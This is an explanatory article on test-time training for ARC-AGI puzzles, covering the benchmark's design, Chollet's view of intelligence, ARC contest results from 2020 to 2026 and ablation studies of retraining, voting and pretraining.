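# Test-time training on ARC-AGI and Chollet's case for test-time adaptation

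## What ARC puzzles test, and how a model can adapt to one

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of small visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It is now called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Most people find this fairly easy, but neural networks did very badly at it for years. From 2023, the best contest entries retrained a network on each puzzle while solving it, which researchers call test-time training. Chollet came to distinguish more broadly between AI models that stay fixed after training and systems that adapt while they work on a problem, with test-time training in the second group. Whether the scores support this view depends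 on what the puzzles measure and what changes inside a system when it solves one.

### A puzzle with three demonstrations

In this made-up ARC-style puzzle, each digit stands for a colour: 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey.

```
Demonstration 1     2 0 0        2 2 2
                    0 0 0   →    0 0 0
                    0 0 0        0 0 0

Demonstration 2     0 0 0        0 0 0
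                    0 1 0   →    1 1 1
                    0 0 0        0 0 0

Demonstration 3     0 0 0        0 0 0
                    0 0 0   →    0 0 0
                    0 0 3        3 3 3

Test input          4 0 0
                    0 0 0   →    ?
                    0 5 0
```

A demonstration is an input grid paired with its correct output grid. The rule here is that a coloured cell spreads along its whole row. The first demonstration also fits a simpler rule, "paint the top row red", but the second demonstration excludes it. The test input goes slightly beyond the demonstrations because it has two coloured cells instead of one. The correct output has a yellow top row, a black middle row and a grey bottom row.

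Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours. Each has two to seven demonstrations and one to three test inputs, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024). The rules vary far more than the example suggests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into families: picking out objects, rotating or reflecting shapes, reading spatial relations such as containment, counting, completing a pattern, and doing several of these in sequence.

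The solver has to produce the entire output grid, and an answer with even one wrong cell scores zero. It gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet's original rules gave three) and succeeds if either is exactly right, a convention known as pass@2. Lucky guesses hardly matter, because even the puzzle above, with ten possible colours for each of nine cells, has a billion possible answers. The second attempt mainly helps a solver that has narrowed the possibilities to two plausible rules.

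Which puzzles a score comes from also matters. The original collection had 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 private ones for competitions (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). In 2024 the organisers added a "semi-private" set of 100 for testing companies' closed models. Anyone can download the public puzzles with their answers, so a developer can tune a system on them, and they may be in a language model's training data. Only the organisers can score a system on the private puzzles. Entrants submit their program, which runs without internet access.

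Even so, entrants could learn a little about the private puzzles from each score, which helped show which changes to a program worked. Every ARC competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them in that time. The public evaluation puzzles have generally been easier than the private ones, which is a reason not to compare scores on the two sets directly.

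### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet built the test because he was dissatisfied with how researchers measured progress. Benchmarks usually measure skill at a task, which depends heavily on the knowledge of the task that developers build into a system (Chollet calls this priors) and the practice they give it (experience). With enough of either, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task. A Go program that beats every human player may have gained its skill from millions of practice games, and it may be unable to play any other game.

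Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his formal definition, a task counts for more when its test situations differ more from what the system has practised, and for less when the system needed more priors and experience to master it. Two systems with the same score can therefore differ in intelligence if one needed much more practice than the other.

*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, applies the definition to a puzzle by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. In the example, the experience is three pairs of grids and the skill is filling rows. To keep priors equal between people and machines, Chollet limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes the persistence of objects, simple counting, and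 basic geometry such as symmetry and connectedness. The puzzles don't require language or facts about the world.

An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't include how many similar puzzles a system practised on before the test, even though this definition requires counting them. ARC's design addresses this indirectly by making each hidden puzzle different enough that practice on other puzzles should not help much, but how well that works has to be tested.

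The first large trial was a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. It drew 913 teams, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which has run the contests since 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) scored above 1% on the private puzzles. Two people who tried those puzzles scored 97% and 98%. We would expect this from Chollet's argument, since a network that has learned 400 known rules has no obvious way to deal with a new one. But the networks of 2020 were also small by later standards and had few puzzles to train on, so we can't tell from this result whether they failed mainly because they couldn't adapt to new rules or because they lacked size or training data.

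The winning entry scored about 20% by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the demonstrations. This was also a problem for the benchmark, because such a search involves little abstraction. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly with variations on the same search.

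### Three versions of the benchmark

That weakness was one reason for a second version, and there is now a third. ARC-AGI-1 is the original 2019 set, in which many puzzles depend on a single transformation. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several interacting rules or steps in each puzzle, so brute-force search is less effective. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, drops the solved examples and puts the player into small turn-based games without stating the rules or the goal.

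A harder version of the row-filling puzzle illustrates the kind of rule ARC-AGI-2 uses. Suppose the cell spreads along its row when the grid has a red border and down its column when the border is blue. Each half of the rule is easy, but it is hard to notice that the border decides which half applies. To keep the new puzzles fair, the designers tested candidates on 407 people and kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. People took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average.

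In ARC-AGI-3 the grid is 64 by 64 cells with 16 colours, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. A score on the grid puzzles is the percentage of puzzles solved, but a score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how few actions the system takes. The credit for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline action count to the system's, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25% for that level, and if it takes 100 it gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

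Test-time training became known for its results on the two grid versions, and the best systems have now nearly solved both. *PotARCin* describes ARC-AGI-1 as close to saturation, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the latest contest.

### Three ways to meet a new puzzle

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on some example. After training, the developer normally freezes the weights, and everyone uses the same ones.

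The simplest way to give such a model a puzzle is in-context learning. The user gives the model the three demonstrations and the test input as text, and the model generates the missing grid. The weights don't change. Only the input text and the internal activity it produces differ between puzzles, and neither carries over to the next one. Language models learn many tasks this way, but Akyürek and colleagues note that they often struggle when a task is unlike their training data, and ARC is a standard example.

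A model with frozen weights can still adapt to a puzzle by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It might propose a rule, find that the second demonstration contradicts it, and try another. Chollet later counted such reasoning, along with program search and weight updates, as "test-time adaptation", a wider category than test-time training.

Test-time training changes the weights themselves, for one puzzle at a time. It rests on the fact that the demonstrations come with their answers, so they can serve as training data. For the row-filling puzzle it would go roughly like this:

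1. Hide the output of the third demonstration and treat the first two as the examples. This gives a practice puzzle with a known answer. Hiding each of the others in turn gives two more.
2. Multiply the practice puzzles by augmentation, which means making altered copies whose rule stays recognisable. Turning every grid in the puzzle by 90 degrees changes "fill the row" into "fill the column", which is just as consistent a rule. The eight possible rotations and reflections turn three practice puzzles into 24, and swapping colours adds many more.
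3. Adjust the weights in a few small steps, so that the model's error on these practice puzzles falls.
4. Give the adjusted model the real puzzle, with all three demonstrations in its input, and let it answer.
5. Throw the adjustments away and begin the next puzzle from the original weights.

If θ₀ stands for the original weights and D for the set of practice puzzles, the procedure starts at θ₀ and searches for new weights θ that make the total error over D small. The model then answers with θ in place of θ₀. Akyürek and colleagues keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added on top of them, because this takes far fewer computing resources. The structure of the network and the training recipe stay the same from puzzle to puzzle. The procedure doesn't use the answer to the test input, since the solver doesn't have it. The demonstrations are still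 in the input at step 4, so this form of test-time training adds to in-context learning rather than replacing it.

Another approach, program synthesis, won in 2020. The system searches for an explicit program that turns every demonstration input into the matching output, then runs that program on the test input. A very short program solves the example by finding the highest number in each row and writing it into every cell of that row. The candidate program changes throughout the search, but the programming language, its basic operations, and the weights of any neural network that helps propose candidates stay fixed.

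The main advantage is that the system can check a program against the demonstrations before answering. The drawback is that the search is large. With 100 basic operations there are 100 million possible sequences of four, and many puzzles need longer ones. A program that passes the check can also still be wrong. "Write the highest number" and "write the leftmost colour" both reproduce all three demonstrations, and they give different outputs only on a row with two colours. *ARC Prize 2024* uses "induction" for methods that first find an explicit rule in this way, and "transduction" for methods that produce the output grid directly, such as the test-time training described above.

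### Test-time training before ARC

The idea of adapting a model to each test case is older than ARC. Akyürek and colleagues trace it to Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik's 1992 work on local learning and Thorsten Joachims's 1999 work on transductive learning, in which a learner refines its parameters or hypotheses after receiving the test inputs.

The term "test-time training" in its modern sense comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), Sun, Wang and colleagues wanted classifiers to cope with pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. A new picture has no label to train on, so they used a side task that supplies its own answers. They rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The side task shares its early layers with the classifier, so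 training on one also alters the other. For each picture, they trained the network for ten small steps on the side task, had it classify the object, and then discarded the changes. On video frames, this method reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for the same network with frozen weights.

That gain is modest, and the training signal behind it was indirect, since predicting an angle helps only if it uses the same features as naming the object. An ARC puzzle provides a much better signal because its demonstrations are solved examples of the same rule that the test input requires. The team MindsAI took advantage of this in its winning entry in the 2023 ARC competition.

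## Scores on hidden puzzles: MindsAI and the ARC Prize

The ARC contests are good evidence of how well complete systems handle puzzles their developers have never seen. In each contest, every program runs on the same hardware with the same time limit. In 2024, a program had up to 12 hours on one P100 graphics processor for 100 private puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* puts the computing cost of an entry at no more than about $10. Since 2025, programs have had 12 hours on four newer L4 processors for 240 puzzles, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026). Half of those puzzles are semi-private and are used for the leaderboard scores during the contest, while the other half are private and are used to decide the prizes.

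These limits cover only the run, so a team can train its model beforehand for as long as it likes, on as many practice puzzles as it can generate. A typical entry combines a pretrained language model, a stock of practice puzzles, retraining on each hidden puzzle, and a method for choosing between candidate answers. The leaderboard gives one score for the whole program, so it can't show which of these parts produced the result. To find out, someone has to run the same entry with parts switched off, as Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI did with their own system.

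### MindsAI's method

In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) argue that testing a frozen network on ARC leaves out half of deep learning: the optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights. In their view, the network and optimiser learn new abstractions together, so they kept running the optimiser during the test, a method they call test-time fine-tuning.

MindsAI uses LongT5, a small language model for long inputs. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another team's ARC entry that uses a LongT5 with about 200 million weights, one-fortieth the size of the model that took first prize in 2024. LongT5's encoder processes the whole puzzle, written out as rows of digits, and its decoder then produces the answer grid one digit at a time.

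Most current language models have only a decoder, in which each symbol can draw only on the symbols before it. A decoder-only model therefore processes the first input grid before it has any information about the matching output. In LongT5's encoder, every cell can draw on every other cell from the start. Cole and Osman found that LongT5 worked much better than decoder-only models of similar size, though they couldn't tell whether the two-way processing or some other feature of the design was responsible.

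Before the contest, Cole and Osman trained the model on language tasks, computer code and ARC-like puzzles. Code helped more than language, perhaps because understanding a program requires keeping track of its details. Many of the puzzles came from generators that string together basic grid operations at random, and the model had to name the operations as well as produce the output. Cole and Osman deliberately gave these puzzles more information than a solver needs, because when the demonstrations left a rule ambiguous, the model tended to store a default answer in its weights instead of working out the rule from the examples.

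During the test, the system retrains briefly on altered copies of the puzzle's demonstrations, as in the general procedure for test-time training. Cole and Osman update all the weights instead of a small adapter, mainly because this is simple and reliable.

The retrained model then answers the puzzle several times through a procedure called AIRV, for "augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote". In the row-filling puzzle from the previous section, it would work like this:

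1. Augment: turn the whole puzzle by 90 degrees, so that rows become columns. Other rotations and reflections give further versions.
2. Inference: have the model predict the output for each version.
3. Reverse the augmentation: turn each predicted grid back to the original orientation.
4. Vote: count identical grids and submit the most common ones.

Suppose five of eight versions lead to the correct grid, with a yellow top row and a grey bottom row, and the other three lead to three different wrong grids. The correct grid wins with five votes, against one for each of the others. Cole and Osman point out that there are many possible wrong grids but only one correct grid, so errors tend to be spread across different grids while correct answers all count toward the same one. Voting won't help if the model applies the same wrong rule in every orientation. Because voting doesn't change the weights,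 it can also be used with a frozen model.

### What voting and retraining each added

Cole and Osman tested three configurations on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two hours on a P100 for each run. They also trained a smaller and a larger LongT5, but had the resources to use only about 10% of the training data for these. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model | Frozen, plain prediction | Frozen, with AIRV | Retrained on each puzzle, with AIRV |
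|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small, about 10% of the data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, about 10% of the data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The paper's headline figures, a boost of "up to 260%" from AIRV and a further 300% from test-time fine-tuning, come from the first row. Both are ratios of scores, since 13 is 2.6 times 5 and 39 is three times 13. The increases are 160% and 200%, or 8 and 26 points. AIRV is compared with the same ARC-trained model making plain predictions, and fine-tuning is compared with that model already using AIRV. Cole and Osman didn't report a run with fine-tuning but without AIRV, so we don't know how much fine-tuning would have achieved alone.

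In the baseline, with frozen weights and no voting, the model solved only about 5% of the private puzzles, even though it had already been trained on a huge number of ARC-like puzzles.

Yet the practice seems to have mattered a lot once the weights could change. Retraining added 26 points for the model with all the data, and only 7 and 8 points for the two models with a tenth of it. The large model scored best of the three with frozen weights but well below the base model after retraining. Cole and Osman suggest that long practice fixes the basic ideas of ARC in the network, which leaves room to learn the specifics of a new puzzle. This is plausible, but the three models differ in both size and data, and a larger model also gets through fewer training steps in two hours. Testing a base-size model with 10% of the data would have shown whether the amount of data explains the difference.

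They also propose two ways in which retraining could help on a single puzzle. First, it could correct a wrong hypothesis. In one of their examples, the answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line, but a solver could easily assume at first that the thinnest line matters. Second, if the model already has the right rule but gets one or two cells wrong, retraining could help it apply the rule more precisely. Only the first is clearly a case of learning a new rule, but ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid, so either improvement turns a failure into a success. The 26 points could therefore come mostly from either one.

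### The ARCathon and the first ARC Prize

An early version of this system won the 2023 ARCathon, the last ARC contest before the ARC Prize. MindsAI had a score of 33% on the private puzzles when the contest ended. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a symbolic ARC solver, describes the 2023 contest as the first in which transformers, the networks behind modern language models, succeeded by updating their weights on each puzzle.

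In 2024 the new ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, and 1,430 teams took part. None came close to 85%, but MindsAI had the highest score. *ARC Prize 2024* records the team's best score during the competition as 55.5%, which is the better figure for the contest itself. Cole and Osman give 58%, citing the ARC Prize website. That score probably came from a later run, since they attribute it to a version with more optimisation and more ARC training, but they don't give its date.

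MindsAI was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The ARChitects took first place with a score of 53.5%. The two teams' scores differed by about two percentage points, so their systems were about equally good.

The ARChitects used an 8-billion-parameter language model and, like MindsAI, retrained it on each puzzle's demonstrations, but they chose their answers differently. Their program collected every candidate grid to which the model assigned a probability above a threshold. It then rotated and reflected the puzzle and measured each candidate's probability in each view. A correct answer should be probable in every view, whereas a wrong one may be probable only in some.

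Two teams tied at 40%, about 15 points behind the top two entries. Guillermo Barbadillo combined test-time training of a much smaller language model with program synthesis. The other team, alijs, used the kind of brute-force search that had won in 2020. So although the top two entries both relied on retraining on each puzzle, retraining did not guarantee a better score than search.

*ARC Prize 2024* makes a stronger comparison, stating that no system that predicted grids directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%. Cole and Osman later reported a somewhat higher frozen-weights score, 18% for their large model with AIRV, but this is still far below MindsAI's 55.5%. MindsAI's own rise from 33% to 55.5% is harder to interpret. Both contests used the same 100 private puzzles, so some of the improvement may come from what the team learned from its earlier scores. The team also had another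 year to improve its training data, including with a new generator that could produce endless variations on the 400 public training puzzles.

The open-source rule had a lasting effect on the contests. MindsAI's success encouraged other teams to develop their own versions of test-time training, but they had the ARChitects' code to build on, not MindsAI's.

### Lower scores on ARC-AGI-2

The 2025 contest used the new, harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and scores fell sharply. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports private scores of 24.03% for NVARC, 16.53% for the ARChitects and 12.64% for MindsAI. No other team reached 7%.

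NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They reused the ARChitects' 2024 design with a smaller model, of about 4 billion parameters, and trained it on 3.26 million samples made largely from synthetic puzzles. During the contest run, their program trained a new LoRA adapter for each puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) describes the final entry as an ensemble that also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises its answer. The run cost about 20 cents per puzzle.

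The ARChitects themselves had moved to a different kind of model, which their write-up describes as a masked-diffusion language model. It starts from a grid of blank cells, fills them in, and can then revise its guesses. They also changed how the model represents positions, so that it uses rows and columns instead of a single line of text. Chollet and colleagues list the entry among three that made progress in "test-time training and ensemble techniques", but credit its improvement over the 2024 system to the new architecture. It is unclear how much the entry gained from weight updates.

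MindsAI continued to base its system on test-time fine-tuning. It added larger ensembles of augmented predictions, new pretraining methods and tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the tokenizer splits the input text into units.

Some sources report slightly higher scores for two of these entries. ARC Prize's results post lists both 15.42% and 12.64% for MindsAI, and Nguyen and Trinh report 27.64% for NVARC. The 15.42% and 27.64% figures are probably leaderboard scores on the semi-private puzzles, since each is about three points above the entry's private score.

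Chollet and colleagues conclude that test-time training was responsible for the top scores of both 2024 and 2025. The contest results fit this but can't establish it, because nobody entered NVARC's system with the retraining switched off. The 2025 ranking does suggest that training data made a large difference among teams that used the method. NVARC started from a published design and scored well above its inventors, and its most obvious change was the number of synthetic puzzles it trained on. The low scores also show that retraining on the demonstrations was far from enough for puzzles that combine several rules, at least with models that fitted the contest hardware in 2025.

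### Frozen reasoning models on the same hardware

In 2026, other teams built on NVARC's published code. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined it with a program search that uses no neural network and processes all 240 puzzles in under five minutes. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, and they conclude that the two approaches work better together than separately.

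That result is somewhat uncertain. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model repeatedly and averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Scores for identical configurations had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a single score of 31.53% could partly be luck.

Nguyen and Trinh also tried to improve the model itself. Further training on 1,920 real puzzle records, followed by better scheduling across the four processors, raised the average to 33.06%. They then generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but no model trained on them did better. NVARC had won with synthetic puzzles the year before, but the benefit of such puzzles evidently doesn't grow in proportion to their number.

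Nguyen and Trinh made much more progress with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. These models had some preparation before the run but didn't update their weights on individual puzzles. The first, with 27 billion parameters, could generate about 62,000 tokens (pieces of text) per test input within the 12 hours. That was enough for one long attempt at each input but not two, so they started a first attempt on every input before allowing any second attempts. They also had the model write a Python program after each answer and checked the program against the demonstrations. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of such changes to the procedure and less because of training.

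The second model has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. Nguyen and Trinh removed many of its least useful components so that it would fit in memory and could work on more puzzles at once. The model scored 56.67% with a tool for checking programs.

These scores aren't a fair comparison of retraining and reasoning, because the reasoning models are newer and have roughly 7 and 30 times as many parameters as NVARC's. But under the 2026 limits, a team no longer had to update any weights during the run to get the highest score. In 2024, every leading system that predicted grids directly had updated its weights during the run.

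### The 2026 winners

Scores were much higher in the final ARC-AGI-2 contest. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Chen received roughly $450,000, including money from the separate competition for papers. The four teams above 85% shared a further $150,000.

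Under ARC Prize's 2026 rules, entrants had to publish their code before receiving an official private score. This meant a team could no longer top the private results while keeping its method secret, as MindsAI had in 2024.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe either a frozen model that writes and checks programs or a model that retrains on each puzzle. EconoTimes adds only that the test was offline and its puzzles hidden. Neither account establishes that Chen's system updated its weights, so the 91.25% score shouldn't count as a success for test-time training in the narrow sense. It does show that a program on modest hardware can solve nearly all of these puzzles without outside help.

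MindsAI's members had become the core research team at Tufa Labs, the second-placed team. Tufa Labs also won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. The lab had already won a small trial contest on these interactive games in the summer of 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, its entry scored 12.58%, with Dries Smit as lead developer and Cole as adviser. That contest ranked teams by the number of levels they completed, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

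Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June 2026 with an agent called The Duck, built on an openly available language model with 27 billion parameters (ARC Prize, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*). The software turns the game state into Python variables. The model writes code to examine them, takes an action, checks the result and continues. To stay within the model's input limit, the system deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions and recent history. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and using images.

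The published description of the Duck doesn't include any weight updates. The system adapts through its input and the code it runs, both of which change as it plays. Tufa Labs had absorbed the pioneers of test-time training on ARC, but it took the lead in the new contest with this system. The lab had until November to change the design, so its winning entry may have worked differently.

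## Controlled experiments on what test-time training adds

Controlled experiments change one part of a system at a time, so they can show how much the weight updates contribute. Akyürek and colleagues ran the best-known set, using Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They released the work in November 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Retraining a language model on one puzzle

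Akyürek and colleagues first trained the models on ARC-style puzzles in general, using sets of about 600,000 synthetic puzzles. Small programs made these puzzles, and each program can generate any number of puzzles that follow one rule. Some programs imitate the 400 public training puzzles, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote another 6,426 programs. This stage changed all the weights, and work on every test puzzle starts from the resulting model.

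The next step is to leave out each of the test puzzle's demonstrations in turn, which gives three practice tasks for the row-filling puzzle. For each task, the procedure adds two versions with the examples in random order, which makes nine. (Two examples have only two possible orders, so at most six of the nine are different.)

It then makes altered copies of the tasks. Besides the usual rotations, reflections and colour swaps, it shifts the grids by up to four cells, doubles their size and so on. The paper lists 20 transformations besides colour swaps. Applying each once to all nine tasks would add 180 tasks, for a total of 189. Akyürek and colleagues capped the set at 250 to save time, and by the same arithmetic a puzzle with four demonstrations would slightly exceed it.

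Training then reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the correct grids:

```
L(θ) = Σ(d in D) [ Σ(n = 2 to K) ℓ(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ; θ)
                   + ℓ(y* | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x*; θ) ]
```

As before, D is the set of practice tasks and θ is the weights in training. K is the number of examples in a task. The grids xₙ and yₙ are the input and output of example n, and x* and y* are the input and output of the held-out pair. ℓ is the cross-entropy, which adds up, over the symbols of the output grid, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct symbol. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01. The loss is the total error on the held-out output and on every example output except the first.

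The formula omits the first output because nothing before it indicates the rule. The second output is already informative. In the row-filling puzzle, a model that infers "paint the top row red" from the first, red demonstration will predict the blue one incorrectly and incur a large loss.

The updates change only the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, U and V, to a frozen weight matrix W, so the network computes with W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries, while U and V together have about 1 million at the rank of 128 used here. Each puzzle gets its own adapter. Training goes through the practice tasks twice, two at a time, for at most 250 small updates.

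The adapted model then answers the real puzzle many times, in different orientations and with the demonstrations in different orders. The program chooses among the answers by voting, as in MindsAI's earlier AIRV procedure, but in two rounds. The first round selects the most common answers within each orientation, so a wrong grid can't win just by appearing many times in one orientation. The second selects two grids from those answers. Two-round voting worked better than a single vote, and nearly as well as always picking the correct grid when the model had produced it. Finally, the program discards the adapter.

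### Removing one component at a time

To measure the contribution of each component, Akyürek and colleagues took 80 public evaluation puzzles, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty. These are the results for the model with 1 billion parameters:

| Version of the procedure | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 29 |
| Lower-precision weights (to save memory) | 26 |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 |
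| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| No examples in the input during training | 18 |
| No transformed copies | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

A later version of the paper gives some of these counts as percentages. Out of 80 puzzles, 5 is about 6% and 29 is about 36%.

Removing the transformed copies lowered the score most, by 16 puzzles. This could be because the model needs variety or because it gets much less training, since two passes over nine tasks allow only nine updates. Training on input-output pairs without other examples in the input lowered the score by 11. So the updates seem to help partly by making the model better at using the examples in its input, not only by storing the puzzle's rule in the weights.

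The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to six times, applies only to the small model, which went from solving 5 puzzles to 29. The model with 8 billion parameters went from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles, a 2.6-fold increase. Both models gained about the same number of percentage points, roughly 30 for the small one and 29 for the larger one. The small model's ratio is higher because it solved almost no puzzles beforehand.

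The 29-point gain includes the effect of voting, which Akyürek and colleagues added at the same time as the training. In the 80-puzzle experiments, they aimed to change one component and keep the others at their best settings, so the 24 extra puzzles should come from the weight updates. However, they had also used those puzzles to choose settings such as the learning rate, which may have raised the full procedure's score.

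*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* separates the effect of training from that of voting more cleanly on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks such as putting adjectives in the right order or matching parentheses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model received ten solved examples of each task, had no preliminary training on similar tasks, and gave a single answer to each question. It scored 50.5% with the examples only in its input and 57.8% with test-time training on them. The standard errors averaged 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

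This 7.3-point gain must come from the updates, and it is much smaller than the gain on ARC. Twelve tasks improved by at least two points, but two got worse by at least that much, including evaluating Boolean expressions, which fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the method suits tasks with a regular pattern and helps less with step-by-step computation. That would help explain why it does so well on ARC, but they leave the question open.

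### Whether program search is still necessary

Akyürek and colleagues concluded that explicit symbolic search is not the only way to improve abstract reasoning. They tested this with BARC, a system by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues that has one model that writes programs and another that predicts grids directly. BARC's grid predictor scored 39.3% on the public evaluation puzzles, and 53.0% with Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training and voting. BARC already had its own test-time training, so the 13.7-point gain measures the advantage of one version over another.

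The original grid predictor solved 42.2% of the puzzles that BARC's program writer could solve, and the retrained one solved 73.5%. A network with no program search can therefore solve most of the puzzles that the search solved, which is good evidence for the conclusion as worded. But the retrained predictor still failed on about a quarter of them. Combining the two methods gave a score of 61.9%, slightly above the average person's 60.2% and higher than either method scored alone.

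The network also relied heavily on programs written in advance to generate its practice puzzles, and the hand-picked transformations encoded knowledge of which changes leave a rule recognisable. The experiment therefore shows that a solver can work without search during the test, but leaves open whether it needs symbolic knowledge.

Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the public puzzles may have been in Llama's original training data. This could have raised the final scores, but it can't easily explain the gain from test-time training, because the model without test-time training had the same exposure. The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, 14 points lower than on the public ones. The researchers attribute the drop to a difference between the two sets, which is plausible because the public puzzles are generally easier. They did not analyse the errors across the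 full set, so we don't know which kinds of rule test-time training helps with.

The method was also too slow for the contest. It took about 12 hours to run on 100 puzzles using an A100. Contestants had the same amount of time for the same number of puzzles, but on a P100, a far less powerful processor.

### Small networks that learn the rule only through training

A language model has the demonstrations in its input, so in principle it could solve a puzzle without updating its weights, but some later networks can't. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, by Hu, Cy and colleagues, treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. Its network, VARC, receives a single grid and a task embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the puzzle's rule. For a new puzzle these numbers start out random, so the network has no information about the rule until it trains on the demonstrations.

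VARC, which has 18 million parameters and was never trained on text, solved 54.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. That is slightly more than the much larger language model in BARC solved after retraining. A combination of several trained networks solved 60.4%. On ARC-AGI-2, VARC scored 8.3%.

Hu and colleagues traced the score to several sources. Without earlier training on other puzzles, it fell to 26.4%. Without the features designed for images, such as two-dimensional positions and random changes of scale, it fell to 26.8%. With one attempt per puzzle, the trained network scored 35.9% from a single view of the grid and 49.8% from a vote over 510 views. Voting therefore added about 14 points, but the network could not have reached 35.9% without test-time training.

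Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, varied the amount of training before and during the test. They used VARC and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises its answer. For each network, they combined five amounts of pretraining, including none, with four test-time budgets. Each test-time budget used either 51 or 1,001 altered versions of the puzzle and, for a puzzle with three demonstrations, showed the network a demonstration pair either about 15,000 or about 300,000 times in total. They tested all 40 combinations on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. They pretrained only on real ARC puzzles, whereas Hu and colleagues had added about 400,000 synthetic pairs.

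More presentations during the test raised the score in all 20 comparisons, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM, but VARC's computing time for the 400 puzzles rose from at most 18 processor-hours to at least 190. With the number of presentations fixed, more altered versions helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. More variety therefore doesn't always help, and the large loss that Akyürek and colleagues saw without transformed copies may be partly due to less training.

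The scores without pretraining are the most striking.

| Network | Best score without pretraining | Best score with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |

VARC solved over a third of the puzzles when it started from random weights and trained only on altered copies of each puzzle's demonstrations. In Chollet's terms, it had almost no experience of other puzzles, although its design suited to images and the choice of alterations gave it some priors. An earlier method, from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, also learns only during the test, by searching for a compressed description of the puzzle.

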